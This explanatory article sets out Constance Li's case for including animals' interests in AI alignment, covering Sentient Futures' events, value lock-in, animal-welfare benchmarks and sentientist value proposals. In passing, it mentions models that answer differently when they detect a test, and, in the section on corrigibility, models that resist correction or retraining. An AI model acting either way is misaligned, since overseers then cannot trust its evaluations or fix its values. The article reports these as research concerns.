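# Constance Li's argument that AI alignment must account for non-human animals

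## Who Constance Li is and where she has made her case

Constance Li is a physician and animal advocate who founded Sentient Futures, a small nonprofit concerned with how artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies will affect animals and any machines that may turn out to have feelings. She argues that if developers build AI systems to serve only human preferences, those systems will carry forward the way people treat animals now, including on factory farms. As such systems run more of the world, that treatment could become very hard to change, which writers on the long-term future call value lock-in. Li wants AI systems to account for animals' interests early, while companies and governments are still deciding how the systems should behave.

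In AI research, alignment means making a system pursue the goals and values its makers intend. An assistant that deletes every message when its owner asks for a tidy inbox is badly aligned. The alignment target is whatever the system is aligned to, such as a user's instructions, human preferences in general, or the interests of every being that can feel. For example, one version of the software that runs a chicken shed might do exactly what the farmer asks, which is to produce cheap meat, while another also gives weight to whether the birds are in pain. Both can be well aligned, but to different targets, and Li disputes the choice of target.

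Sentience is the capacity to feel, and so to suffer or enjoy. A dog feels pain when someone steps on its paw, whereas a smoke alarm reacts to smoke but presumably feels nothing. Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. The philosopher Peter Singer, author of *Animal Liberation*, gave an example in UnchainedTV's *AI & Animals* (2026), a recorded conversation with Li and with Aditya Karanam of the charity Animal Ethics. Singer said that when asked what you can do with a dog, most AI models suggest walks and games, but when asked about a chicken, they give recipes. He credited this observation to his colleague Yip Fai Tse and thought some models, particularly Claude, had since become a little more sensitive. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, so that one system could keep a firm's accounts, draft its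 contracts and plan its research.

Li's first audience is the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out where their money or working time does the most good. Someone with a thousand dollars to give might compare the good it would do if spent on malaria nets or on campaigns against cages for hens. Much of Li's writing about AI is on the EA Forum, the movement's public discussion site.

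### From medicine to animal advocacy

Li says she became an animal advocate in 2001, when she was 12. Nearly a decade later she came across effective altruism and chose a medical career for "earning to give", which means taking well-paid work in order to donate the income. She is board-certified in physical medicine and rehabilitation, and she founded a telehealth company to fund her donations. According to Hive's *Our People*, she also led a successful campaign for cage-free eggs at Rutgers University, started a vegetarian society at her medical school and co-founded a volunteer group in Philadelphia that traps, neuters and returns stray cats.

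When she tried to decide where the money should go, she was shocked by the limits of the organisations and communities then working on animals within effective altruism. She moved from funding such groups to building connections between them. In August 2023 she joined Hive as co-founder. Hive, an online community of farmed-animal advocates, now has more than 5,000 people in over 100 countries. It was previously called Impactful Animal Advocacy. Balderson, Li and AllisonA (2024) announced the new name in *Introducing Hive* and restated the group's mission to end factory farming.

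Li's older forum comments contain little about AI, but in them she was already asking whether well-developed methods for doing good had left someone out. She now asks people who work on alignment much the same question. When others discussed cash transfers to poor households in Africa, Li asked how they had counted the farmed animals that people eat as incomes rise. She also wanted fish included in the calculation for free malaria nets.

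Accounts of how Sentient Futures began differ slightly. Hive describes the organisation, first called AI for Animals, as an initiative that started inside Hive. Sentient Futures (2026) traces itself to a volunteer project of early 2023, some months before the date Hive gives for Li's arrival. According to Li's current forum biography, she co-founded Hive first and founded Sentient Futures later. Her order is the safer one to follow, and it fits the history of the first conference she ran, which volunteers planned in a private channel of Hive's Slack workspace.

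### The conference series

Li's series built on earlier academic work. Singer and Tse, and separately the researcher Soenke Ziesche, had already argued for including animals in AI ethics, and in October 2023 Singer and Tse held a conference on the subject at Princeton with Leonie Bossert and Thilo Hagendorff. Li's count of the series appears to begin with that event, a single track of lectures and panels given mostly by philosophers. Some attendees kept talking in the Hive channel, which led to a London conference in 2024. It had a day of lectures, a two-day "unconference" in which participants proposed and ran the sessions, and a week of working side by side. About 60 people attended in person, and it cost about $6,000.

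The third event, at the University of California, Berkeley, on 1 and 2 March 2025, was much larger. Li (2025), in *AI for Animals 2025 Bay Area Retrospective*, reported nearly 550 participants, about 250 of them in person, and a cost of about $74,000. In-person attendance had roughly quadrupled since the year before and spending had risen twelvefold, so the cost per in-person attendee rose from $100 to nearly $300. The money covered housing for some 50 people, a proper venue, catering, paid help and an app for arranging meetings. Ticket sales brought in about $23,000.

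The speakers at the roughly 80 sessions included Singer, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering with technology. Ziesche and Adrià Moret gave a talk on the case for including animals in AI alignment, and Nicholas Dupuis gave a short one on value lock-in. Other sessions covered shrimp farms, firefly counts and cameras in slaughterhouses. Li herself appears in the published programme only as a host of office hours. This reflects her role, which is more often to bring together the people who make the case than to make it on stage herself.

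The 85 people who answered the conference's feedback survey had made seven new connections on average, and thought three of those might speed up their work. Li and her colleagues call this field building, by which they mean developing the people, contacts, funding and knowledge that later projects need. The survey is fair evidence that the conference built a network, but it doesn't yet show that any animal is better off. A field builder would reply that it is too soon to expect such evidence.

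Two more events followed in 2025. The London event, from 30 May to 1 June, cost about $36,000 and drew about 115 people to University College London, with up to 60 at the weekend unconference. Its organisers reported almost 900 participants, but more than 750 of those were views of a video stream. Sentient Futures also told donors that its conferences had more than 1,600 participants in 2025, a total it could not have reached without counting stream views as people. Among those who attended both parts in London and filled in the form, 25 preferred the unconference and four preferred the conference. The New York event that October was entirely an unconference and cost about $20,000.

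*Sentient Futures Summit Bay Area 2026* (Woodward, 2025) describes the sixth event, planned for 200 to 300 people in San Francisco from 6 to 8 February 2026. The advance guest list included Lewis Bollard, who directs farm animal welfare grants at the funder Open Philanthropy, and Jan Leike, alignment lead at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *Sentient Futures Summit Bay Area 2027* (Li and Zoe L, 2026) announces a seventh, also in San Francisco, for 12 to 14 March 2027, and Leike is again on the tentative list. The guest lists suggest that Li's argument is reaching people who decide how AI models behave, few of whom were at Princeton, though being listed does not mean that a guest endorses the argument.

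Between conferences, the organisation runs an online course on AI and animals, a project incubator, a Slack community of more than 1,500 members and, since April 2026, a residency in San Francisco. The autumn round of the course had room for only about 100 of some 300 applicants.

### Why AI for Animals became Sentient Futures

AI for Animals changed its name in 2025. Li said at the time that the new name better matched the goal of making the future go well for all sentient beings, and that it did not tie the organisation to one theory of how its work should lead to results. The first reason reflects her view that the capacity to feel is what matters, whatever a being's species. Anyone who rejects speciesism on those grounds will have trouble explaining why feeling should matter in a body made of flesh but not in one made of silicon.

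That argument gives a reason to care about an AI system if the system can feel, but it leaves open whether any can, and speakers at Li's events disagree about this. At the 2025 London conference, Pearce argued that digital sentience is unlikely in the near term, while Bradford Saad treated the mistreatment of AI systems that might matter morally as a possible large-scale catastrophe.

Some animal advocates object that the wider scope diverts money from animals that are certainly suffering now to machines that may never suffer. The objection has some merit, since advocates who work on digital minds have less time for hens. Artificial minds took up a small part of the Berkeley programme in March 2025, but one of the two days in New York that October.

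The objection that this work diverts money is weaker, at least as it applies to Li, because the sums are small. Her three conferences in 2025 cost about $130,000 together, and the organisation's year-end appeal had raised $40,000. The wider scope may also bring in money, since Li noted that funders interested in both animals and digital minds came to Berkeley. Her event reports don't show whether such funders would otherwise have given the same sums to farmed animals. The objection is stronger for larger donors who fund both causes, because they do choose between them.

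### What Li has said herself

Li seems never to have set out the whole argument in one essay, so readers have to piece together her reasoning from comments, event reports and interviews. In June 2026 the EA Forum's page on Sentient Futures listed thirteen posts. Six advertise conferences, courses and other programmes, and four look back on past events. The other three are about a set of test questions for AI models, a forecasting tournament and a wargame in which players negotiated as AGI arrived. Only three of the thirteen list Li as author, and all three are about conferences.

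This is partly deliberate. Li told a critic on the forum that ideas in the field change so fast that any official statement of its reasoning would soon be out of date. She would rather equip people who already agree than persuade the public. Most of the community's conversation is therefore private. Members sent 9,388 messages on its Slack in one month, 4% of them in public channels. This approach may be a sensible use of a small staff, but it leaves outsiders who want to test the argument with less material than they might expect from a community of this size.

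Li's longest recent recorded interview is *How AI could improve the lives of trillions of animals* (2026), a 53-minute episode of The Existential Hope Podcast released on 2 April. The podcast comes from a programme of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes hopeful visions of technology. The chapter titles cover factory farming, Li's career, sensors on farms, communication with other species and genetics. One chapter covers the change of name and whether AI systems might matter morally. No chapter title mentions alignment or lock-in, so her argument about AI values seems to have been only one of many topics.

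The UnchainedTV conversation from the same month is the better source for her words, though its transcript often groups several speakers under one label, so readers have to keep track of who is speaking to whom. The occasion was an Animal Ethics documentary, also called *AI & Animals*, in which Li appears. When the host, Jane Velez-Mitchell, asked what animal advocates should do, Li began, "I don't have a great idea of what to do". She then said they should at least start paying attention to the systems now entering farms, which are "still in their infancy", before large industry interests back them.

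The film makes the case far less tentatively. The narrator calls the task among the most important and urgent that animal advocates face, and warns that it may soon be too late. Animal Ethics counted more than 9,400 views in the first two months, so many people will have heard the film's version of the case before Li's.

Li and her allies differ on substance as well as tone. Velez-Mitchell wanted AI trained to think like a vegan animal rights activist. Li was wary, saying that ordinary users might stop using a model that lectured them on veganism when they asked how to make a leather handbag. Singer proposed that people tell AI companies they are leaving for a competitor that treats animals better. Li preferred to find cases where a model recommends harming an animal and report them to its developer, assuming the company had probably overlooked them. She said it would take a lot before she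 recommended protests.

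## Why AI that follows human preferences could make animal suffering permanent

Li's case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems will make many of the decisions that affect animals.
2. An AI system that serves human preferences also serves the preferences that keep factory farms in business.
3. Values and systems become hard to change once they take hold.
4. So people must build animals' interests into AI beforehand.

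Li has said something close to each numbered point, mostly about farm equipment, and her allies have made the broader claims. The numbering and wording are not hers.

Li gave her version of the first premise in the UnchainedTV conversation, where she talked about automated farms and self-driving cars. Singer said that if AI runs factory farms, it will control the lives of perhaps 200 billion vertebrates a year.

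The second premise is partly Li's. A viewer asked which features of language models are associated with less concern for animals. The transcript doesn't name the person who answered, but Karanam later credited Li with part of the answer. She said nobody knows yet, but she suspected weak reasoning and a readiness to do whatever the user asks. Such a model would agree to run a factory farm for maximum profit, which "could be pretty bad depending on who the user is". The wider claim, that models pick up speciesism from the human writing they train on, comes from others, including Singer. He made it in an article he co-wrote for the magazine Nautilus, adding that developers work to reduce biases against groups of people but make no comparable effort for animals.

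On the third premise, Li called the window for acting before industry money arrives "really, really small". An unnamed speaker in the Animal Ethics documentary went further, saying the technology will be "incredibly hard to change" once it is everywhere. The film supports this with history, arguing that nobody acted before factory farming, fish farming and insect farming became widespread, and that banning an established practice is harder than preventing it. These claims do not quite amount to "permanent", a word Li did not use in that conversation, though the conclusion is her own.

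### A farm controller with no hostility to animals

The second premise can sound like an accusation of cruelty, but it doesn't need one. Take an invented farm with invented numbers. A company sells software that decides how many chickens to keep in a shed of 1,000 square metres, and the software picks whichever option gives the highest value of

profit + *w* × welfare

Profit is in dollars per flock. Welfare is the average bird's score from 0 to 100. The weight *w* is how many dollars of profit the software will give up for one more point of welfare.

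| Birds per square metre | Profit | Welfare | Value at *w* = 0 | Value at *w* = 100 | Value at *w* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $9,000 | 60 | 9,000 | 15,000 | 27,000 |
| 18 | $12,000 | 45 | 12,000 | 16,500 | 25,500 |

At *w* = 0 the software ignores the chickens' welfare and chooses the crowded shed, because it earns $3,000 more. The roomier shed scores 15 points higher on welfare, so the software chooses it only when 15*w* is more than 3,000, which means a *w* above 200. At *w* = 100 the company could truthfully advertise that its software considers welfare, but the software would still choose the crowded shed.

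The choice of measure matters as much as the weight. Suppose the company adds up the birds' scores instead of averaging them. The roomier shed holds 12,000 birds and scores 720,000, while the crowded one holds 18,000 and scores 810,000. The crowded shed now has both the higher profit and the higher welfare score, so it wins at any positive *w*. If the company then subtracts 50 from every bird's score, so that a bad enough life counts as negative, the totals become 120,000 for the roomier shed and minus 90,000 for the crowded one. The roomier shed can then win again if *w* is large enough.

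Like a human farmer who cares only about profit, a controller with *w* = 0 will still protect the birds when that pays, because dead chickens earn nothing. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Lewis Bollard on the 7 most promising ways to end factory farming*, Bollard explained why software might be worse for the birds than the farmer. He said the animals' biology now limits how far farmers can push them, and AI could work out how to push them further and still keep them alive.

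The example fits an AI system that serves a farm's owner better than one that follows everyone's preferences, because some shoppers will pay more for products from animals that lived better. The second premise is therefore easiest to defend as a claim about who will instruct the AI.

### What language models have absorbed about animals

Somebody types in the weight in the chicken shed, but nobody does that for a language model, which picks up much of its attitude to animals from human writing and later training. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) set out to measure that attitude with SpeciesismBench, a benchmark, or fixed set of test items for scoring and comparing models.

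The benchmark has 1,003 statements in the voice of an ordinary user, such as someone praising a pair of buffalo-hide boots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them and three people checked them. More than half are about meat, and the rest cover hunting, fur, leather and other uses of animals. The researchers asked 17 models two questions about each statement, whether it is speciesist and whether it is morally wrong.

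On average, the models labelled 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% morally wrong. Even the strictest model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled just over half morally wrong. The models gave that label to statements about fur in 49% of cases and to statements about meat in 28%, which is roughly the ranking one would expect from people in Western countries.

The 86% is less impressive than it looks because every statement in the set counts as speciesist, so a model that always gave that answer would score 100%. The 34% is harder to dismiss, but it is a fault only if buying leather boots is wrong, which most people who own them would deny. The result still supports the second premise, which is only that models will adopt the prevailing view of animals, whether or not that view is mistaken.

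Comparisons with people gave more mixed results. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 7, where higher means more speciesist, American adults averaged about 3.6 and seven models scored between 1.8 and 3.3. But when only one of two sinking boats could be rescued, the models nearly always saved one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs. Adults favoured humans less strongly, and children much less. In a third test, a human and a chimpanzee both needed the same medicine. When told that the two had equal mental abilities, people still chose the human, while the models had no preference. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models give weight to mental ability where people give weight to species. If so, models could still give little weight to animals with lower mental abilities, such as chickens.

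The team found the clearest double standard when it asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating an animal. The models complied 59% of the time when the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, but refused 95% of the time when it was a cat, dog or dolphin.

The results give little support to Li's hunch about weak reasoning. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini ranked 16th of the 17 models in condemning speciesist statements. Claude Sonnet condemned 30% of the statements in version 3.5, 19% in version 3.7 and 21% in version 4. DeepSeek's reasoning model, however, condemned more than DeepSeek's chat model. More capable models did not reliably condemn more of the statements, so it would be unwise to rely on progress alone to fix the problem.

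The study covers only English and Western habits, and models that detect a test may answer differently outside it. The models it tested date from 2025 or earlier and have since been replaced, so the percentages are weak evidence about the systems people use now.

Several benchmarks followed in 2026. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, introduced ANIMA, a set of 26 questions on subjects from farming and town planning to fictional species. A model can't do well on it by refusing to discuss animals. Written answers don't show what a model will do once it has tools and a job, so *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) tests models that act as travel agents, and *HarvestBench* (2026) measures whether AI agents will pay to avoid killing animals. *HarvestBench* comes close to measuring *w*, and for an argument about who runs livestock sheds, a model's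 actions are better evidence than its written answers.

### Three routes to lock-in

Even if AI models share the common view of animals, that view would still have to become entrenched to make animal suffering permanent. This could happen through the models themselves, through laws, or through farm technology backed by an industry. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* also lists wild ecosystems, with the suffering in them, among the things that AI could lock in or expand.

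A model's values could pass to its successors because developers use existing models to write and grade training material for new ones. The values could also pass through people. Jotautaitė and colleagues point out that models shape attitudes as well as reflect them, since people use models to study, write and make decisions. Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align* (2026) similarly argues that models influence which arguments come to seem reasonable. A student who keeps getting answers that treat farming as normal may later write text that trains the next model.

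So far, though, models' values have kept changing. Claude's rate of condemnation fell by about a third between two versions, and Anthropic has since added concern for animal welfare to the constitution that guides Claude's training. Values would lock in this way only if developers stopped correcting their models or left the correction to the models themselves. That could happen, but the benchmark scores are not evidence that it has begun.

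Laws are a more familiar way to entrench current farming practices. Since 2011, six American states have passed "ag-gag" laws, which make it a crime to record on farms or to possess or share the recordings. Subsidies can have a similar effect by influencing which equipment farmers buy. In April 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a farm bill that would let the government pay up to 90% of the cost of some precision farming technology, up from 75%, and would offer loans of up to $500,000 per farmer. Li described this as an opportunity on the EA Forum. She wrote that the government had been offering to pay three quarters of the cost for years and that most advocates who want to change farming didn't know. However, the passage she quoted covers technology for conservation practices, so an advocate who wanted to fund welfare monitoring this way would have to argue that it qualifies.

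### Precision livestock farming and the first mover

Li's own examples mostly concern technology backed by an industry, such as precision livestock farming, which uses sensors, cameras and software to monitor and manage farmed animals. Collars record when cows eat and rest, microphones pick up coughing, and cameras recognise individual pigs by their faces. Li calls this an emerging system, as opposed to a legacy system that relies mainly on human labour. She thinks advocates should ask which they want to work on.

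Self-driving cars are the other emerging system she discusses. Nobody can teach every driver to avoid small animals, she said, but "we could teach one algorithm" to do it. She has admitted that other effective altruists are skeptical of her idea of including animals in the safety rules for these cars, because they expect it to achieve little and suspect it would happen anyway.

The car example also fits poorly with the third premise. If one algorithm controls a million cars, one update can change how all of them treat hedgehogs, which should make the system easier to change than a million drivers. But once customers, investors and regulators are happy with the product as it is, the company that owns the algorithm has reasons to turn down an update that costs money. This is why Li so strongly emphasizes acting before the money arrives.

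Li's comparison of "first movers", those who enter a market early enough to shape it, follows from the same idea. She has described two futures for animal farming, one in which people who care about animals move first and one in which the industry does. Whoever moves first would decide what the sensors measure and who may see the results, and later companies would build on those choices. Li would like a group to help the more welfare-minded precision farming companies work together to outcompete those that don't care about animals.

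In her essay *The Next Revolution in Animal Agriculture* for the magazine *Asterisk*, Li described a trade conference she attended in March 2024. She had expected to find a booming business, but investors there told her that venture capital for farm technology had fallen from over $50 billion in 2021 to $15 billion in 2023. American pork producers had lost about $32 on each pig in 2023. Many farmers were still moving their records off paper, and some did not want cameras on their farms.

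To reassure farmers, start-ups were designing systems so that nobody, including the start-up, could see a farm's data without permission. That also keeps the data from auditors, regulators and the public. This is probably the best example in Li's writing of an early design choice that could be hard to undo, regardless of how capable the software is.

Li concluded that the technology would arrive slowly in most places, but that the obstacles mattered least to the largest producers. The use of AI at Muyuan, a Chinese company and the world's biggest pork producer, has since supported her conclusion. *How pork giant Muyuan Group deploys AI* (Lim, 2026) quotes the company's president, who said its farms have more than 3.3 million smart devices that collect over two billion pieces of data a day. He said the devices detect illness early and have reduced both deaths and antibiotic use, and that even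 a 1% improvement in how efficiently pigs turn feed into meat brings a big benefit.

Muyuan sold 77.98 million pigs in 2025 and announced a partnership with Alibaba Cloud in June 2026 to develop a large AI model for pig farming, as Eastmoney's *智能兽医走进全球最大养猪场* (2026) reported. Bloomberg (2026) reported that the company raised $1.4 billion in a Hong Kong share listing and planned to spend about 60% of it on international growth and supply chains.

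Li says such systems are in their infancy, which may be true of most farms but not of Muyuan. If the chance to influence the technology ends once it attracts heavy investment, that chance has already passed at Muyuan, which raises more pigs than most countries do.

It is less clear whether this is bad for the pigs. A pig benefits from getting treatment before it falls seriously ill. But according to Species Unite's *AI robots will be in charge of animal welfare* (November 2026), an advocate who saw Muyuan's system said that it tracks health, not welfare. Li makes the same distinction when she calls health the middle ground between efficiency and welfare. A farmer has a much stronger financial reason to notice a fever than to notice boredom. Critics in Payne's *AI Is Coming to Factory Farms* (2026) say that even software that detects pain may do more to bolster factory farming than to improve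 it. If monitoring makes meat cheaper, people may buy more of it, and many more pigs could live on factory farms even if each one is slightly better off.

Li's essay also contains a counterexample to the third premise. British dairy farms used to kill many male calves within days of birth because the calves would never give milk. In 2021 Red Tractor, a certification scheme that covers 95% of British milk, stopped allowing its farms to do this routinely. Sales of sexed semen, which lets farmers breed mostly female calves, then rose sharply, according to an investor Li knows. It had been on sale since the 1990s. So a practice that is hard to change isn't necessarily permanent. This one changed quickly once a certifier insisted and farmers had an affordable alternative, though few farming practices have such a convenient substitute.

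### The Warsaw wargame

Sentient Futures ran a wargame with 19 animal movement leaders in Warsaw in September 2025 to find out how the movement would cope with AGI. Players represented governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of meat substitutes, advocates, funders and the media. They played four rounds in three hours.

The story began in January 2029, under J. D. Vance's administration in the United States. China was introducing Golden Wing, an AI-run system for caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had built AGI.

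In the first round, the US government banned cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells without raising an animal. The organisers wrote that the ban had a "devastating lock-in effect". Meat substitutes became more common in most other places, where governments came to value them as a secure source of food, but the American market did not change.

Much of what the advocates tried failed. Their campaigns against Golden Wing in Africa made little difference because the chicken was cheap and available. Welfare groups and meat companies began to agree on what farm sensors should measure, but the effort lost momentum, with no law or retailer to enforce an agreement. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked briefly, but once AGI could do their jobs, the government ordered the company to fire them. Chickens made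 one of their few gains when a European Union trade rule blocked Golden Wing's products and China offered a cage-free version to get into the market.

The lock-in in this game came through law and rivalry between great powers, and the values of AI models played no visible part. A language model with perfect concern for chickens would not have lifted the American ban. This gives anyone persuaded by Li's argument a reason to put at least as much effort into governments as into AI companies. The game is weaker evidence that model values don't matter, because none of the roles the organisers list was an AI system.

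The organisers say the game is a starting point for thinking about strategy, not a prediction. It depended on how well the players could imitate the people they represented, and the organisers simplified a lot to keep it moving. Every run ended with the United States and China heading for war, but the organisers had adapted the game from an exercise about an AI race between those two countries. They wrote that next time they would make players spend more of their moves on animals.

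A three-hour game also can't show that anything is permanent. The ban was an executive order, which a later president could cancel. The organisers noted how easily players reversed earlier regulations and welfare commitments, and the advocates' victories would be just as easy to reverse.

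## How animals' interests could be built into AI systems and rules

Suppose a landlord asks an AI system to get rid of the rats in a basement. A system designed to obey the user would order the cheapest poison that works. One designed to satisfy human preferences in general would also consider the tenants' dogs, and perhaps the many people who don't want rats to die slowly. One designed to serve the interests of every sentient being would count the rats' own pain even if no human cared about it, and might start by sealing the holes in the wall.

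Li wants AI to move towards the third target, but other people have developed the most detailed versions of it. Some AI researchers doubt that it is needed, because people care about animals, so an AI system that served human preferences well would care about them too. But Siobhan, a former animal advocacy worker who wrote the EA Forum post *AI and animal welfare*, says human preferences favour cheap meat.

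### Including every sentient being

In 2004 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a goal for a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It should do what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more and had longer to think. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. Adrià Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, keeps the method but changes whose wishes count. His version, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, would work like this:

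1. The designers decide whom to include, since they can't leave that to the AI. Yudkowsky's version includes all living humans. Moret's includes any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, such as a hen, a squirrel or a future digital mind.
2. The AI builds a detailed model of each being's mind, without altering the being itself.
3. It changes each model so that the modelled mind knows more and reasons better, then works out what that mind would want.
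4. It looks for wishes that fit together across all the models, and acts on those.
5. When new beings come into existence, it adds them and repeats the process.

The last step guards against a loophole. If the AI tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create vast numbers of digital minds with very simple wishes, and those wishes would outweigh everyone else's.

In his main argument, Moret compares a plan that includes only humans with one that includes only men, or only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. Few people would accept a plan that relied on men to give women's interests full weight, even though men might do so on reflection. Moret thinks animals have even less reason to trust humans, who already farm them in huge numbers for the taste. He is most worried about suffering on an astronomical scale, for instance if people spread wildlife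 to other planets or ran simulations full of minds that could suffer. Under his plan, the wishes of these animals and simulated minds would count as soon as they existed.

Yudkowsky has objected that animals' extrapolated wishes might lead to results people don't like. Moret admits that nobody knows what a squirrel's extrapolated wishes would be, but he expects the wish to avoid intense suffering to outweigh any predator's wish to hunt. Step 3 seems a bigger problem. A squirrel that can reflect on its values has little in common with a real one, so it's unclear why anyone should have to follow its conclusions on the real squirrel's behalf. Moret answers that an idealised human would also differ greatly from us. That is true, but it weakens Yudkowsky's plan without supporting Moret's.

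Moret also describes ways his plan could turn out worse than the human-only one. The AI might value digital minds enough to create billions of them, yet fail to detect that they were suffering. A mistake could reverse the AI's goal, so that it pursued the opposite of what every being wanted. People who prefer the human-only plan might fight back and leave animals worse off than before. He therefore leaves open whether anyone should try the plan.

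### How much to specify

Nobody can model a squirrel's mind in that detail today, so advocates also need targets they could give current models. In a 2026 newsletter, the advocacy group Anima International arranged such targets on a spectrum from broad values to specific actions. Compassion and fairness are at the broad end, followed by working to reduce suffering and increase happiness in all sentient minds. Formulas are more specific, such as counting one minute of excruciating pain as equal to 100 hours of annoying pain. The most specific targets are instructions such as replacing all animal farming with cultivated meat.

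The newsletter's author is less sure of the more specific targets. The author is 98% confident that AI should treat animals as sentient, 85% confident that it should work to reduce suffering and increase happiness, and 70% confident that it should work to abolish slaughter for food, clothing and research. The author is only 55% confident that an animal's capacity for welfare rises less than proportionally with its number of neurons.

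That last question makes a big difference. Suppose one species has 100 times as many neurons as another, and capacity for welfare is proportional to the number of neurons raised to the power *n*. At *n* = 1, one animal of the first species counts as much as 100 of the second. At *n* = 0.5 it counts as much as ten, and at *n* = 0 the two count equally. Actual estimates also vary widely. The newsletter cites research by Rethink Priorities that put a pig's capacity for pleasure and suffering anywhere from 0.005 to 1.031 times a human's.

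If greater intelligence leads to better moral conclusions, locking today's moral views into a superintelligence could do enormous harm. If it doesn't, leaving moral questions to the AI would be reckless. Li suggests finding the smallest set of values that would still produce a good future for animals. One candidate is to apply compassion and fairness to every being capable of suffering or autonomy. This broad value should also attract more allies and fewer opponents than a demand to end animal farming.

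However, a value this broad leaves a lot undecided. In the chicken shed example, it would mean that *w*, the weight on welfare, was above zero, but not necessarily above 200, the point at which the software would choose the roomier shed.

Li also suggests training models on thousands of practical decisions that most people would accept. For example, a company's purchasing agent should pay a reasonable premium for higher-welfare eggs. The model would work out a general rule from these cases, as philosophers often do. Nobody knows whether that rule would give sensible answers in situations very different from the training cases.

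### Wild animals

In a 2026 comment under *AI and animal welfare*, Li wrote that most animal suffering is not man-made, and that AI is "awful at reasoning about wild animal welfare". She said models default to conservation, biodiversity and leaving nature alone. She gave no measurements, but her claim is plausible because most people who write about wildlife take the same view.

Protecting species and ecosystems, the aim of conservation, can conflict with the welfare of individual animals. Suppose a park ranger asks an AI system whether to treat foxes for mange, a painful skin disease. A conservationist might say no unless the foxes are rare. Someone who cares about the foxes' welfare might say yes, but healthy foxes live longer and kill more rabbits. With fewer foxes, though, more rabbits might starve. Two people who want only to reduce suffering could therefore give the ranger opposite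 advice.

People control how many farmed animals there are, what they eat and when they die, so it is fairly clear what better treatment would involve. For wild animals, an AI system would also need a view on whether most of their lives are worth living and how far people should intervene, and animal advocates disagree about both. Anima International gives the example of gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population over generations. People might one day use them to reduce suffering or even end predation, but a mistake would spread in the same way.

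Li hopes more advanced AI will be able to handle such trade-offs. Until AI can predict the results of intervening in nature, leaving nature alone is a reasonable default, provided the model would abandon that default once there was a safe way to help.

### Obedience and correction

Li's unconfirmed suspicion that obedient models are worse for animals seems to conflict with a basic idea in AI safety. She called such models corrigible, but safety researchers usually use the word for a model that lets people correct it, retrain it or shut it down. They want this because a developer may accidentally give a model the wrong values and can fix the mistake only if the model doesn't resist.

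A model can have one kind of corrigibility without the other. For example, it could refuse to design a crueller cage and still let its developer retrain it. Animals also benefit from the second kind, because a model that accepts correction can't lock in its values by itself. But a developer can also remove the model's concern for animals if customers complain about it.

Michael Dickens, who writes about effective altruism, has ranked 12 kinds of alignment research by how good they are likely to be for animals and other non-humans. He favours work that could give AI general respect for the preferences of all beings over work that makes it do what users want right now. His top two are alignment theory, which includes research on corrigibility, and research on cooperation among many agents. Work on models' character, including constitutions, comes next.

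Training on people's ratings of a model's answers ranks last, because someone who wants dinner ideas will probably mark down a model that brings up chicken welfare. Dickens thought three kinds made little difference and was unsure about the other five, which include methods for reading a model's internal workings. A company could use those methods to find and remove concern for animals.

Dickens ranks obedience to users at the bottom and acceptance of correction near the top, which suggests that Li can worry about AI systems obeying users without opposing people who want those systems to accept correction. He is not an alignment researcher, and he doesn't expect his ranking to matter much because he gives all current research combined less than a 5% chance of solving alignment.

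### What the benchmarks have found

Showing a developer a poor score may be the most direct way to influence it. Li says some staff at AI companies already care about animals and need a good benchmark to persuade their colleagues. Sentient Futures and Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a small research group, therefore created the benchmark now called ANIMA. They renamed it from the Animal Harm Benchmark in May 2026 because another team's test had the same name. It has since grown to 115 questions.

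A second AI model marks each answer against whichever of 13 criteria apply, such as whether the answer mentions harm to animals that the question left out. Inspect Evals' *ANIMA*, a page in the UK AI Security Institute's public collection of tests, gives results for four small models. Overall scores ran from 0.64 out of 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.78 for GPT-5 mini. All four models scored above 0.9 on avoiding prejudice based on species, but none scored above 0.34 on citing scientific evidence of what animals can feel. A model can give weight to animals and still score low for leaving out citations, so the overall score partly measures thoroughness.

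In February 2026 CaML launched CompassionBench, a public leaderboard for such tests. According to Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, the leaderboard should help advocates choose AI tools and put pressure on companies. It also includes *MORU*, a broader test of moral reasoning under uncertainty, on which GPT-5.2 scored highest with 84.4% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowest with 67.6%. Claude's score doesn't fit well with Singer's view that Anthropic leads on animals, though companies have since released newer models. Small AI models mark these tests, and when CaML published ANIMA, it had not yet compared their marks with those of human experts.

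In Sentient Futures' project incubator, the writer of the Anima International newsletter led a team that looked for gaps in how AI models account for animals' interests. Most models said animal welfare was important when the team asked directly. They varied more in whether they identified a risk to animals without a hint, and most in whether they maintained their position when it involved a tradeoff or the user pushed back.

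In the travel agent benchmark, AI models book outings for customers, and some of the available options exploit animals. Inspect Evals' *TAC Evaluation Report* found that models without special instructions avoided the harmful options well under half the time. Adding guidance about animal welfare raised this rate by 47 to 49 percentage points for the Claude models and by 25 for GPT-5.2. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* found that the ten models it tested improved by 17 to 77 points when the travel company's description of itself merely listed animal welfare among its values.

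The model's readiness to change its behaviour for a kind operator helps ethical travel companies, but it raises a concern about farms, where the model may adapt just as readily to a cruel operator.

### Training text and model constitutions

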